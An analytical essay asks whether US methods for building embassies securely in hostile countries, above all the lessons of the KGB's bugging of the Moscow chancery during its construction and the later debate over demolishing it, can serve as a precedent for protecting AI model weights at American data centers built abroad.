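# US embassy construction in high-threat countries as a precedent for AI data centers abroad

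## Embassies, AI data centers and the argument from precedent

A chancery is an embassy's main office building, where diplomats do their classified work. The United States has chanceries in the capitals of its rivals as well as its friends. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built listening devices into a new American chancery in Moscow. Since then, the US government has used Americans with security clearances to build the sensitive parts of embassies in high-threat countries, and has controlled how the building materials are bought, shipped and stored.

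American technology companies are now building data centers abroad to train and run AI. Like embassies, these buildings are sensitive, and a reasonable response to worries about spies in them is that the United States has known for decades how to build securely in hostile countries. This argument from precedent may be a good one, but it depends on details of embassies and data centers that are easy to overlook.

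### Why a spy service would start with the builders

An intelligence service that wants to bug a finished chancery has to get past guards, locks, alarms and searches. Planting a device during construction is much easier, because the walls are open, hundreds of people have a good reason to be inside, and concrete, steel and cable arrive by the truckload. Someone can cast a device into a column, or connect it to the building's wiring so that it never needs a new battery. Once the walls are finished, the device is hidden, and guards at the entrance can't stop it from being used because nobody has to enter the building again.

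Technical penetration is the trade term for hiding devices in a building or its equipment to collect information. An implant is such a device, or an ordinary component that someone has altered to collect, transmit or interfere.

US intelligence agencies follow the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) when they build and manage rooms that hold their secrets. If an agency wants to extend a secure room into neighboring space that it has not controlled at the Secret level, it must first carry out "maximum demolition" of the new area. The agency cannot just search the old walls, which suggests how little the government trusts a structure that outsiders have had to themselves.

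The timing rules follow the same thinking. An agency should settle its security plans with the official who will accredit the room before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs a contract, because it is late to start checking who made the materials once they arrive. Each project also needs a construction security plan, which sets its rules on workers, materials, shipping and access. Officials must approve that plan before they award the contract.

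### Clearances, secure areas and threat categories

A cleared American here is a US citizen who has passed a government background investigation at the Secret or stricter Top Secret level. The controlled access area, inside the chancery, is the part of the mission where staff may handle classified information. Cleared Americans may enter it freely, but other visitors need an escort.

The controlled access area may contain a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF, pronounced "skiff"), a room or building that an agency has accredited for the most closely held American intelligence. A SCIF at an embassy must meet both the intelligence agencies' own standards and those of the Overseas Security Policy Board, which cover diplomatic posts. Where the two conflict, the builder follows the stricter standard.

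How strict the construction has to be depends on the post. The State Department keeps a Security Environment Threat List, which rates places by technical threat, roughly the danger from devices. The rulebook combines that rating with the vulnerability of the building to give three categories:

- Category I: critical or high technical threat, high-vulnerability building.
- Category II: high technical threat, low-vulnerability building.
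- Category III: low or medium technical threat.

(The wording leaves it unclear where a low-vulnerability building at a critical-threat post belongs, though it would be odd to put it anywhere but Category I.)

The categories affect daily operation as well as construction. One example is open storage, which means leaving intelligence material out of its safe when the office closes. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center permits it at Category III embassies only where a cleared American presence, such as a Marine guard, is in the building around the clock. In Categories I and II, agencies are to avoid it, and any exception needs its own certification that the mission cannot do without it. The drafters plainly had offices in mind. An AI data center would fit badly under such a rule, because its secrets are held in several hundred racks of servers that run all night and cannot be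 locked in a safe. The rule does not, however, bind a private company whose secrets are not classified.

The categories are also hard to apply to a data center in, say, Abu Dhabi, because the threat list is classified. A planning document that links a rating to a named city or country normally carries the same classification as the list. Outsiders can learn what the categories mean but not which posts fall into them, so a public claim that some Gulf site "would be Category II" is a guess.

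### What American companies are building abroad

The secret most worth stealing from an AI data center is usually a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Data centers train and run models on accelerators, chips that are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). A site that only answers users' queries still needs a copy of the weights, so theft is a risk there as well as at training sites.

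Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were still in the United States as of May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The question of building overseas has become pressing in the Persian Gulf. That month, President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centers there, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The planned sites include OpenAI's Stargate UAE.

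US companies' interest in Gulf data centers predates those agreements. The AI-policy publication Transformer described an earlier round of deals, including a $1.5 billion investment deal between Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi firm that was building data centers, and a $5.3 billion commitment by Amazon Web Services (AWS) to at least three data centers in Saudi Arabia. The researchers it interviewed attributed this interest to a shortage of electricity in the United States and to how quickly Gulf states can build power plants. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at the think tank RAND, expected model weights to be significantly harder to secure abroad. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, agreed, partly because the United States is less able to investigate and prevent theft outside its borders.

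Data centers in the region face military attack as well as spying. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities in the Middle East, and Iran's military has since publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Cleared workers and guarded shipping would not have stopped the drones. The embassy method is meant to prevent implants, so this is not a flaw in the method, but following it is not enough to make a site secure.

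### An example of 100 megawatts

Sizes are easier to argue about with one building in mind. Assume a data center with 100 megawatts (MW) of computing power, meaning the electricity that goes to the servers themselves. Assume that each rack, or cabinet of servers, draws 140 kilowatts (kW) and holds 72 accelerators. Then:

100,000 kW ÷ 140 kW per rack ≈ 714 racks

714 racks × 72 accelerators per rack ≈ 51,000 accelerators

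Assume, finally, that 1,000 people work on the site at the peak of construction.

All of these inputs are assumptions, and real sites will differ, but the accelerator count is consistent with a real case. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on more than 200 MW by December 2025. That is about 2 kW per chip, compared with 1.94 kW in the example. A server draws 1.34 kW for each of Nvidia's earlier H100 chips, so the same 100 MW would run about 75,000 of them. Cooling and other overheads typically add 10 to 30 percent, so the whole site would draw about 110 to 130 MW.

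A site of this size is large but, according to the same paper, no longer big enough to train the most advanced models. If the embassy method is hard to apply to 714 racks, it will be harder to apply to the most important sites, which are larger.

### The argument

With the terms in place, the argument from precedent can take the following form:

1. Opening: a capable spy service will use construction to penetrate a building.
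2. Persistence: nobody can reliably remove what the service plants.
3. Prevention: the embassy method stops the service from planting it.
4. Resemblance: an AI data center abroad is close enough to an embassy in its target, its adversary and its size.
5. Capacity: the builder of the data center has the authority, money and time to apply the method.

The builder can therefore use the embassy method and expect it to keep out implants during construction.

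Someone could accept everything here about embassies and still reject the conclusion. Data centers may be too different from embassies for the precedent to apply. Companies may also lack the capacity to use the method, even if it works for a government.

Several authors have used other comparisons to discuss the security of AI data centers. In the longest treatment, *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) of the firm Gladstone AI considered how the United States might protect a national program to build AI far beyond human ability. They wrote about a project on American soil, and the public text, which has many redactions, does not mention embassies. They recommend that the government secure data center components as it secures those of fighter jets, and they look to the nuclear chain of command for lessons on who should give the orders. The Brookings paper draws its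 analogy from the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, which concerns political leverage more than spying. The five premises are therefore a reconstruction and should not be attributed to any of these authors.

Harris and Harris provide evidence for parts of the argument. After interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and data center executives, they concluded that "security can't be bolted on later". They warned that a project built from today's components could carry Chinese "trojan horses" into its data centers. They also reported that several teams were studying whether an existing data center could be retrofitted to the necessary standard, and that the preliminary answer was no.

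That only partly matches the persistence premise. Much of their case against retrofitting concerns layout and chip design. To protect against emanations, the stray electromagnetic or acoustic signals that can reveal what a machine is processing, a builder may have to keep servers away from the walls and keep ventilation ducts away from sensitive equipment. Both are hard to do in a finished hall. These are good reasons to plan security from the start, but they would apply even if there were no risk of implants in the building.

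Their evidence on planted devices is more direct, but it is harder to check because it relies on an anonymous former intelligence official and the supporting detail is redacted. They write that screening equipment as it arrives helps but is not adequate against an attacker that controls major parts of the supply chain. The official told them that the only guaranteed defense was full control of every component from the mine to final installation. If the official is right, the argument from precedent has a problem, because the embassy rules do not require anything close to that control. They let agencies buy ordinary building materials from American suppliers. Either the embassy method cannot guarantee security even for embassies, or a data center needs more protection than an embassy does.

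The prevention premise is also difficult to test. If inspectors find no implants in a chancery built by the later method, the method may have worked, or the implants may be too well hidden to detect. A government that did find implants would have good reason to keep the discovery secret.

The comparison with the Moscow embassy looks doubtful in at least one respect. The host government did the spying in Moscow, while the host in the Gulf cases is a business partner of the American companies. That might make a data center safer, since the host has an interest in its success. It might also make the site harder to defend, because a partner expects access that no American ambassador would have offered the Soviet Union. The Brookings list of threats to an overseas data center includes foreign intelligence services, nonstate groups and insiders, with particular concern that a theft could speed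 up China's progress. Pilz told Transformer that a host state could also sell China access to the computers, without anyone having to bug the building.

A data center company would probably dispute the premise about capacity first. An embassy project has the State Department's support and falls under an ambassador's authority, while a data center has a developer and its customers. Harris and Harris found that the security requirements builders follow typically come from contracts with those customers and have no consistent framework. Delay is also expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data center in the United States about $550 million over its life, or 5.5 percent of its value. They acknowledge that their model relies on many contestable assumptions, but even a rough estimate is enough to explain why a company would resist a slower way of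 building.

Even people who want far stronger security feel this pressure. Harris and Harris recommend staffing the national project's data centers with "cleared contractors", the closest they come to the embassy method. But they add in a footnote that the contractors need not hold government clearances, because the official process "takes way too long to be practical", and that well-chosen private firms could do better background checks much faster. They may be right about the private firms, but the government investigation is part of the embassy method, and a builder who replaces it with something faster can no longer cite the embassies as proof that the result will be secure.

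## How the Moscow chancery was bugged during construction

The American chancery that Soviet workers built in Moscow between 1979 and 1985 is the best evidence for the opening premise that a capable spy service will use construction to penetrate a building. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, filled the building's frame with listening devices. American officials expected bugs from the start but let the work continue because they thought they could deal with the devices later.

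### The agreements of 1969 and 1972

American diplomats in Moscow had worked since 1953 in an old apartment building that was cramped, unsafe and easy to spy on, according to *Cleaning the Bug House* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012). The Soviet Union wanted a better embassy in Washington, so on May 16, 1969, the two governments agreed to exchange sites. They gave themselves 120 days to settle the conditions of construction but took more than three years, partly because they disagreed about how much control the host country should have over the builders' work.

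The two governments finally agreed on December 4, 1972, that Soviet workers would build the American embassy with Soviet materials. President Nixon was then pursuing détente, a relaxation of tension with the Soviet Union, and his administration did not want to delay it over building terms. Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, later researched the decision. His *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (1990) lists three reasons that State Department officials gave in internal documents. If Americans built in Moscow, Soviet workers would have the right to build in Washington, where they might spy. Soviet workers might also cost less, and the Soviets had built every other foreign embassy in Moscow.

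The worry about Soviet workers in Washington was reasonable, though Hyde thought it distracted officials from larger dangers. The point about other embassies was much weaker, because it showed only that other governments had taken the same risk.

The savings did not appear either. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Overseas Construction* (1987) that the State Department had expected the whole complex to cost $75 million to $100 million. Congress eventually appropriated $192 million. GAO put much of the blame on the Soviet contractor, which prepared the site slowly and failed to supply suitable materials and enough skilled workers. A second GAO review, *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987), found that security improvements were the most expensive changes to the project.

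### Why precast concrete mattered

The fullest public account of the structure is the National Bureau of Standards' *Report to Congress on the Structural Assessment of the New U.S. Embassy* (1987). Congress had asked the bureau, a federal engineering laboratory, whether the building was sound. The bureau's engineers described how the parts fitted together but did not look into security.

Two American firms designed the building between 1973 and 1976 and chose its structural system. The Soviet contractor then did the detailed structural design, using a system common in Moscow. Soviet manufacturers cast the concrete columns, beams, floor planks and wall panels in advance, and workers assembled them on site. Most columns were 16 inches square and one story long. Workers stacked the columns, welded together the steel bars that stuck out at the ends, and filled the joints with grout and concrete.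 Every structural part except the facing brick was Soviet-made.

When workers pour a column on site, an inspector can look into the mold and see the steel bars before the concrete covers them, but an inspector can see only the outside of a precast column. The bureau's concrete samples did well in strength tests, but a column can pass those tests and still have a cable in it.

It is less clear why the Americans accepted prefabricated parts. *The Crisis of Security at State*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that officials believed the Soviets' claim that their building methods did not permit pouring concrete on site. The Los Angeles Times editorial *The Great Gaffe* gave a more political explanation, saying that the Soviets presented the parts as a gesture of friendship and a way to meet Soviet building codes, and that the White House agreed.

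The technical claim is open to some doubt because, according to the National Bureau of Standards, the contractor did pour some floor slabs on site, in heavily loaded areas and across most of the eighth floor. Slabs are easier to pour than columns, so this does not disprove the claim. Still, precast construction was normal in Moscow, so a proposal to use it would not have looked suspicious.

The Americans also gave up leverage. In March 1977 the State Department let the Soviets start building in Washington, although its own officers had stressed that the two projects should stay on parallel schedules. The United States did not sign its construction contract for Moscow until June 30, 1979. By then, Hyde reported, the Soviet apartments in Washington were essentially complete and diplomats were allowed to move in. The United States could therefore no longer hold up Soviet housing if the contractor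 in Moscow caused trouble.

### Six years of warnings

Work on the site began in 1979. Robert Lamb, an assistant secretary of state, told a House subcommittee in April 1987 that the United States had known of bugging as early as 1979, according to *U.S. knew embassy was being bugged* (1987), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press.

Victor Sheymov, a KGB defector, gave a more specific warning in 1980. According to Hyde, Sheymov repeatedly urged the Americans to stop construction when work on the foundation had begun only six months earlier. He said the KGB planned to put devices in the precast concrete and steel beams, and to tunnel to the foundation so that it could later send listening and video equipment up through the building. It would also add devices to furniture and office equipment as opportunities arose.

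Sheymov did not tell this story publicly until 1990, when much of the bugging was already widely known, so outsiders cannot check how much detail he gave originally. Hyde considered him credible and dated the first independent confirmation to 1982.

That year the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, sent a team to Moscow. The team found the chancery "honeycombed with insecurities", according to an NSA history quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The FBI investigated and agreed that the problem was serious, and officials briefed President Reagan. But construction continued for about three more years.

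Stopping work in 1982 would have cut short the KGB's access to the site, but it might have been too late to save the structure. The National Bureau of Standards reported that the frame was in place by June 1982 and the outer walls were substantially complete by November 1983, so most of the columns and beams had probably been installed before a 1982 halt. Stopping in 1980, when Sheymov gave his warning, could have kept many of them out of the building.

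On August 17, 1985, the acting American project director told the Soviet contractor to suspend work on the chancery, which was about 65 percent complete. The walls, floors and roof were in place, but most of the mechanical, electrical and interior work remained. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987), the project had spent about $23 million of the building's $65 million budget by 1986.

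### Two embassies under construction

The Senate committee compared the Moscow site, where Soviet workers were building the US embassy, with the one in Washington, where American workers were building the Soviet embassy. The Soviets took far more precautions than the Americans did.

| | Soviet practice in Washington | American practice in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprints | Gave rooms no label more specific than "office area"; changed the plans without warning during bidding | Identified virtually every office by name |
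| Concrete | Used only concrete poured on site | Used precast parts that Soviets made elsewhere, with no American supervision |
| Materials | Inspected everything on site and often stopped work over questions | Inspected less strictly and put the pace of work first |
| Watchers | Used about 30 people to supervise an average of 100 American workers | Used 20–30 Navy Seabees (construction troops) to watch 600–800 Soviet workers |
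| Workers' movements | Enforced a fixed daily work schedule and a badge system | Had no effective system |
| Perimeter | Kept it tight, with many cameras inside and outside the buildings | Installed sensors and cameras, which "mishaps" soon disabled |

The KGB learned from the labels on the blueprints where to put its best devices. There was similar carelessness at other posts. In *Embassy Blueprints* (1987), GAO reviewed 16 firms that were designing communications centers for 49 diplomatic posts and found that 10 lacked the security clearance that State Department rules required. The Senate committee also noted that the American contractor in Moscow had employed a Soviet émigré as a design engineer. He returned to the Soviet Union shortly after the project, and investigators could not establish whether he had worked for the KGB.

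Vaguer labels would have been of limited help, because builders could have guessed from the eighth floor's concrete vault walls that secrets would be kept there.

The Americans could have seen little of the work because they had so few watchers. They had one for every 20 workers at best (30 Seabees for 600 workers) and one for every 40 at worst (20 for 800), while the Soviets had roughly one for every three. A data center with 1,000 workers would have about 300 watchers at the Soviet ratio and 25 to 50 at the American ratio.

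Hyde gave an even lower figure for the American side. He wrote that the 1979 contract limited the State Department to nine supervisors on the site, and that sometimes only five were there. He may have been counting a different group from the Seabees. Because there were no badges and no fixed schedule, a Seabee who saw a stranger on the sixth floor could not easily tell whether he belonged there.

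More watchers would not have solved the problem of precast concrete, however, because even 300 Seabees at the site could not have seen what went into a column at a Soviet plant. The most damaging work may have happened away from the site, though the committee's comparison can make the American failure look like a long list of lapses there.

The Soviets had a particular reason to be strict, because the United States had tried to bug the apartment buildings in their Washington complex in 1979, according to John Carl Warnecke, an architect who helped design it. *U.S. Bid to 'Bug' Soviet Embassy Told*, a Washington Post story carried by the Los Angeles Times, gives his account. He said that after finding the devices, the Soviets took apart sections of their new chancery and X-rayed every inch of steel the night before workers put it up. They also refused all precast concrete from outside the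 site. When the consulate building was finished, they spent three months X-raying its outside walls.

This is one man's account, but if it is right, two rival services independently saw construction as a chance to plant devices. That would strengthen the opening premise, because the Moscow case would not just reflect a peculiarity of the KGB. The Soviet precautions may still have failed. The Senate committee compared how the two sides protected their buildings but did not say whether the Soviet chancery was free of American devices.

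### What the inspectors found

The official record clearly documents the scale of the bugging but gives few details of how the devices worked. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported a "truly massive" Soviet program to put electronic surveillance devices throughout the structure, but kept the details classified. Secretary of State George Shultz toured the building in April 1987 and spoke publicly of "a honeycomb of listening devices" in its walls and columns, Time reported.

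The strongest confirmation came in December 1991, when the KGB's chief, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador a file of plans and a case of electronic devices and told him they showed how the KGB had bugged the embassy. American officials doubted that he had handed over everything.

Air & Space Forces Magazine, drawing on congressional reports and State Department histories, gave more physical detail:

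- Someone had altered lengths of rebar, the steel bars that reinforce concrete, so that they worked as transmitters.
- Some devices were at points where workers had welded steel beams together.
- One wall contained a sophisticated power source shaped like a bow tie, which the inspectors called "batwing".
- Workers had thrown unconnected diodes, wrenches, pipes and other junk into the concrete.

These details are plausible and partly match what reporters heard at the time. For example, Time reported that investigators had found reinforcing rods, apparently meant to be antennas, in five pillars. But the magazine published its history 25 years later and does not give a source for each device.

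Other press accounts, which relied on anonymous officials, went further. Gertz (1987) reported in the Washington Times article *Soviets' elaborate bug network makes embassy 'listening device'* that the prefabricated columns contained coaxial cables and that there were microphones throughout the floor planks. His sources also described about 500 metal brick supports that the Soviets had wired into a network, and steel beams that could pick up the vibrations of code machines. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tiny U.S. Embassy 'Bugs' Called Decoys for Big Ones*, intelligence sources said that whole prefabricated sections worked as listening devices and that the hundreds of small bugs inspectors had found were decoys.

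Public records show mistakes in both articles. Gertz wrote that the Soviet workers left the site in August 1982, but the Senate committee wrote that they stayed until the summer of 1985. The Los Angeles Times described a building with five completed floors, but the National Bureau of Standards' engineers had inspected all eight. These mistakes are a reason to be cautious about the articles' descriptions of the devices, though they don't prove the descriptions wrong.

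The sources may also have wanted to influence the decision on whether to demolish the building, which officials were then debating. Senator William Cohen, the committee's vice chairman, indicated that the CIA favored demolition and the State Department opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Urges Demolition of U.S. Chancery*. An official who wanted it demolished had good reason to describe the building to reporters as one giant bug.

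The public record does not include a full map of the system or a technical explanation of how its parts worked together. It also cannot show how well the system would have performed, because inspectors found the devices before diplomats moved in. The case is therefore good evidence that a spy service will plant devices during construction, but much weaker evidence about how many secrets they would have collected.

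### Why the decoys worked

The KGB could hinder each of the several methods used to search for hidden electronics. For example, a radio receiver can detect a device only while it is transmitting, and the Los Angeles Times' sources said that some of the Moscow devices would not activate for a year or two.

Another standard tool sends out a radio signal and measures what comes back. Semiconductors, the materials in diodes and transistors, return a distinctive signal even when they have no power. That makes the tool useful against a sleeping transmitter, but a loose diode in the concrete gives a similar response. (Published accounts do not identify the inspectors' equipment, though Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that the diodes and junk were there to frustrate electronic scanners and metal detectors.)

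If a wall contained 10 working devices and 990 loose diodes, a scanner that responded to all of them would give 1,000 alarms, 99 percent of them false. Because the false alarms would look like real ones, inspectors might have to drill into the concrete to tell them apart. Time reported that workers broke into one wall with pneumatic drills to reach a suspicious object and found an empty beer can.

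Metal detectors were even less useful, because reinforced concrete is full of steel. Wrenches and pipes in the concrete made the readings more confusing, but an altered reinforcing bar would have been hard to find even without them, because inspectors expected steel there.

Decoys can also mislead inspectors into thinking they have found every device. Hyde (1990), in *Embassy Moscow*, pointed out that a spy service might be wise to let its opponents discover a few bugs for this reason. He did not claim to know that the KGB had done this, but the possibility shows why finding many bugs was not reassuring. The inspectors had no way of knowing how many remained.

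### "Find and neutralize"

American officials knew that the Soviets might bug the building, but planned to let them build it and deal with any listening devices afterward. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the officials began a program to detect the devices, and the intelligence agencies believed that they could neutralize whatever they found.

Lamb defended this approach before the House subcommittee. He said the State Department had a strategy for finding the devices, and that its construction staff had known about the bugging and reported bugs as they came in.

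There was a reasonable case for the strategy. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense who investigated the building for Shultz, testified that Soviet technology had once been far enough behind for Americans to detect and neutralize the devices. The United States also had a lot of practice finding bugs, and by 1960 it claimed to have recovered more than 100 from its missions and residences in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Diplomats in Moscow were also used to working in a building they assumed was bugged. When Shultz visited in 1973, officials told him he could talk privately only in an electronically protected, boxlike room inside the embassy. A new building with rooms like that perhaps did not need to be completely free of bugs.

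The record of successful searches offered limited reassurance because it included only the devices that searchers had found. Hyde noted that Americans had recently discovered microphones that had worked for many years in their Leningrad consulate. In 1952, technicians had found a tiny microphone inside a carved wooden Great Seal, a Soviet gift that had hung for years in the American ambassador's residence. George Kennan, the ambassador at the time, recalled that standard detection equipment had revealed nothing. The device was almost impossible to detect unless someone outside the building activated it with a radio beam.

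Lamb conceded that the strategy had fallen short because the Soviets had used the structure itself as a huge listening device. The searchers had expected to find bugs they could remove from the building, but they could not remove a column that held up the floors above it. Hyde reported that earlier efforts to remove and study the devices had left engineers worried about the building's structural integrity.

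Schlesinger told senators in June 1987 that the Soviets had closed the technological gap with the United States and had been ahead in some areas. After investigating, he concluded that the Americans did not yet understand the technology in the building or the strategy behind it. This made the system especially difficult to neutralize, because inspectors who disabled one part could not be sure what the rest would do.

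The search also started too late. According to the Senate committee, it began "in earnest" only after construction stopped in the summer of 1985, when a huge structure was already in place. The inspectors assumed that some of the bugs were active, so they worked in silence, often without light or heat. According to Gertz's sources, they did not get their first hard evidence until late 1986, when they removed several devices from columns and floor planks.

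The inspectors uncovered an enormous operation, and the committee praised their ingenuity. They were much better at finding devices than the strategy's critics sometimes suggest, but the strategy required them to find nearly all the important ones and then make them harmless. The committee thought fully countering the system would be extremely difficult, if not impossible.

A protected room might still have worked if the State Department had accepted bugs everywhere else. Arthur Hartman, the American ambassador from 1981 to 1987, argued that the embassy could operate securely despite the bugging. But the Los Angeles Times' sources feared that even the most sensitive vaults in the new chancery would be vulnerable. Hyde also objected that people cannot confine every mention of secret work to a few uncomfortable rooms. Even gossip about schedules and quarrels at work could help the KGB choose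 whom to recruit.

### Who was to blame

The failure had three technical causes. The devices were hidden inside precast parts, they resembled ordinary building materials, and American detection equipment was not good enough to find the whole system or show how it worked. Better scanners might have helped with all three.

The terms of the 1972 agreement were a problem that no scanner could have fixed. American negotiators wanted an agreement and better relations, so they accepted Soviet labor and materials and, later, a low limit on the number of American supervisors. Once the Soviet apartments in Washington were nearly finished, the United States had a harder time demanding new terms. Schlesinger said the United States had mainly itself to blame if it let the Soviets cast columns and beams off-site.

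The diplomatic terms do not explain why construction continued after the warnings, because the State Department could stop work and eventually did. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed bureaucratic inertia, turf wars and poor coordination between agencies. The State Department split its security and building work among at least three offices. The NSA history describes the department as suspicious of NSA "meddling" in embassy affairs. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Suspected Embassy Spying for Years* (1987) reported that resistance and rivalry between agencies had left serious problems at the Moscow post unsolved. Lamb admitted that the American supervisors of the Soviet laborers had no security clearances until the end of 1986, more than a year after work on the chancery stopped.

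People involved disagreed about who was most at fault. In *Embassy Security*, a former State Department official told Engelberg (1987) that the department had taken security seriously but had not done enough. Some blamed the State Department for ignoring intelligence warnings to avoid a diplomatic row and a long delay. Others blamed the intelligence agencies for being confident that they could find and remove every bug.

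Hyde thought it was probably both, and the two mistakes seem to have made each other worse. Negotiators had little reason to fight over precast concrete while intelligence agencies believed they could find whatever was inside it. The concrete was already in the building by the time that belief looked doubtful.

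## Whether a bugged building can be made safe again

The persistence premise is that nobody can reliably remove what a spy service plants during construction. Its best public test is the argument from 1987 to 1994 over the Moscow chancery. Officials argued about how much of the structure to replace, and none of the leading proposals relied on finding every device and finishing the building as planned.

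Without the bugs, the repairs would have been minor. The National Bureau of Standards, which left security out of its estimate, estimated that a contractor could fix the structural defects in less than a year if the building were in the United States. The bureau put the cost at $1.46 million for a building in Washington, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Later in 1987, the Reagan administration considered an $87 million plan for dealing with the bugs.

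### All of it, or only the top

The Senate committee wanted to demolish the chancery and start again. In closed hearings, witnesses had expressed no confidence that any countermeasure could guarantee that people could talk safely in the building. The committee concluded that "a significant level of doubt will always exist" about secret work there. Despite the money already spent on the building, it thought keeping it would only lead to more spending for no foreseeable gain.

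James Schlesinger, the former defense secretary who investigated the building, thought much of it could be saved. Time's *Bugproofing The Embassy* reported that he proposed keeping the lower five floors for routine work, rebuilding the top three, and adding a six-story annex for the most sensitive activities. The lower floors would stay bugged. The Los Angeles Times' *Millions Needed to Salvage New U.S. Moscow Embassy* reported that he said this could work as long as Americans did all the rebuilding in the most sensitive areas. He expected the work to cost "many tens of millions of dollars" and take at least two and a half years.

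The two sides were partly answering different questions. The committee asked whether anyone could trust the building, while Schlesinger asked which rooms needed to be secure. Bugs on the second floor might be tolerable if diplomats could protect their secrets on the floors above.

The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Getting the Bugs Out* raised two objections to his plan. The United States did not yet understand Soviet eavesdropping technology, so it could not be sure that nine new floors would be safe beside five bugged ones. The plan also needed Soviet consent to bring in American builders, and in return the Soviets would probably ask for a project at their Washington embassy that let them install more listening equipment.

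Hyde added that the KGB had spent heavily to bug even the nonsensitive parts of the building. The KGB presumably expected useful intelligence from them, and the United States had an 85-year lease.

The CIA took a position in between. *NSPG Meeting Re* (1987), a declassified CIA briefing memo, contains talking points in which the agency's director recommends that President Reagan dismantle and rebuild "significant portions" of the chancery. The director adds that replacing the whole building would be best if time and money were no constraint.

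In September 1987 the administration rejected Schlesinger's plan and began to discuss rebuilding the top five floors for $87 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *5 Floors of U.S. Embassy May Be Rebuilt*. Keeping the other three floors would have saved only about 20 percent of the roughly $109 million that the State Department had earlier estimated for a completely new building. The next day, officials told Congress they would wait at least a year before deciding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Decision a Year Away on U.S. Moscow Embassy, Congress Told* (1987).

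Officials used the year for more studies. In October 1988, two months after the consulting firm BDM finished its study, Reagan decided to tear down the Moscow chancery. "We have no choice," he said, Time reported. Officials had also considered partial demolition and soundproof "safe rooms" inside the existing rooms, but rejected both as less secure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Raze Bugged Moscow Offices*.

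### What each option would have left standing

Reagan left office three months later, and the Bush administration studied the question again and reached the same answer in late 1989. The State Department asked Congress for $270 million. Hyde gave estimates for that plan and its main rivals in 1990, but warned that they were unreliable because nobody had done detailed studies.

| Option | Soviet-built parts that would remain | Estimated cost |
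|---|---|---|
| Replace the top three floors | Lower five floors, basement and foundation | $202 million |
| Replace the top five floors | Lower three floors, basement and foundation | $225 million |
| Demolish and rebuild | Basement and foundation | $270 million |
| Finish the building for unclassified work and add a secure annex | Everything | $320–350 million |

Between April and September 1990, GAO reviewed the proposal and three alternatives priced at $222 million to $336 million. One alternative was to tear the building down to the fourth floor and rebuild from there, and another was to build a new office building on a different site and turn the old one into apartments. The third was to build a secure eight-story annex elsewhere and finish the old building for nonsecure uses. The State Department disliked all three because they did not fully meet its security needs, cost too much or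 took too long. GAO did not assess those security needs.

The options that kept the whole building may not have saved money. Officials told Hyde's colleagues in Congress that converting offices into apartments would cost more than building apartments from scratch, and that prospective office tenants were not interested. Visitors to the converted building could also have been a security risk to the new one next door. Buying and preparing more land would have added at least two or three years.

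Partial demolition would not have saved much either, since replacing three floors would have cost 75 percent as much as replacing all eight. The likely reason is security, which GAO found accounted for most of the $270 million. A builder has to clear workers and guard shipments whether it replaces three floors or eight.

Even the demolition plan left the basement and foundation in place. Some critics thought this was dangerous, and they had reason to, since the defector Victor Sheymov had warned of a KGB plan to tunnel to the foundation. The administration replied that it could minimize the risk and that the KGB might penetrate a new foundation too. So every plan that reused the site put secure rooms above Soviet construction, and the disagreement was over how much of it to keep.

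Some people argued for keeping the old bugs, because a new building would give the Soviets a reason to install better ones. Hyde thought this was a mistake. An old microphone is still useful if it works, and the Soviets had gained more from ingenious hiding places than from advanced electronics. They could use those hiding places because they made the parts and supplied the workers, and a new agreement would allow neither.

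He conceded that nobody could swear a rebuilt chancery was free of bugs. The aim was to ensure it wasn't full of them and to make new attempts riskier for the KGB. This is a more useful standard than the Senate committee's, because if any lasting doubt were a reason to demolish a building, there would be a case for demolishing the replacement too.

Demolition also had an intelligence benefit. Because American diplomats lived next to the chancery, workers could not dynamite it and would have to take it apart piece by piece. Hyde thought investigators could study the devices as workers removed them and then look for similar ones in other embassies.

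The Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 16–0 against the plan, largely because its members thought it wasteful, and Congress did not fund it for 1991. During the long search for a safe building, American diplomats stayed in their old, insecure one. When it caught fire in the spring of 1991, KGB agents came in with the Soviet firefighters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When the Walls Have Ears*. The State Department admitted that some classified computer disks and documents had gone missing.

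### Why a list of the bugs was not enough

In December 1991, the KGB's chief, Vadim Bakatin, handed over the bugging plans and told Ambassador Robert Strauss he hoped the Americans could now finish the chancery and move in. Strauss thought Bakatin was sincere. Bakatin had discussed the handover with Soviet leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and hardliners accused him of treason for it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

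Strauss still could not use the building. He told Bakatin that people would believe the KGB had handed over three-quarters of the bugs and withheld the rest.

Checking such a list, however, cannot show that it is complete. Suppose it showed 300 devices, and inspectors found all 300 where the plans put them. They would get the same result whether the KGB had planted only those 300 or had planted 400 and left out the best 100. Finding an unlisted device would prove that the list was incomplete, but failing to find one would prove little unless the inspectors' equipment was good enough to find bugs without the list. Schlesinger had said in 1987 that the Moscow devices had not shown up on X-rays and that Americans discovered them only with a new kind of detector.

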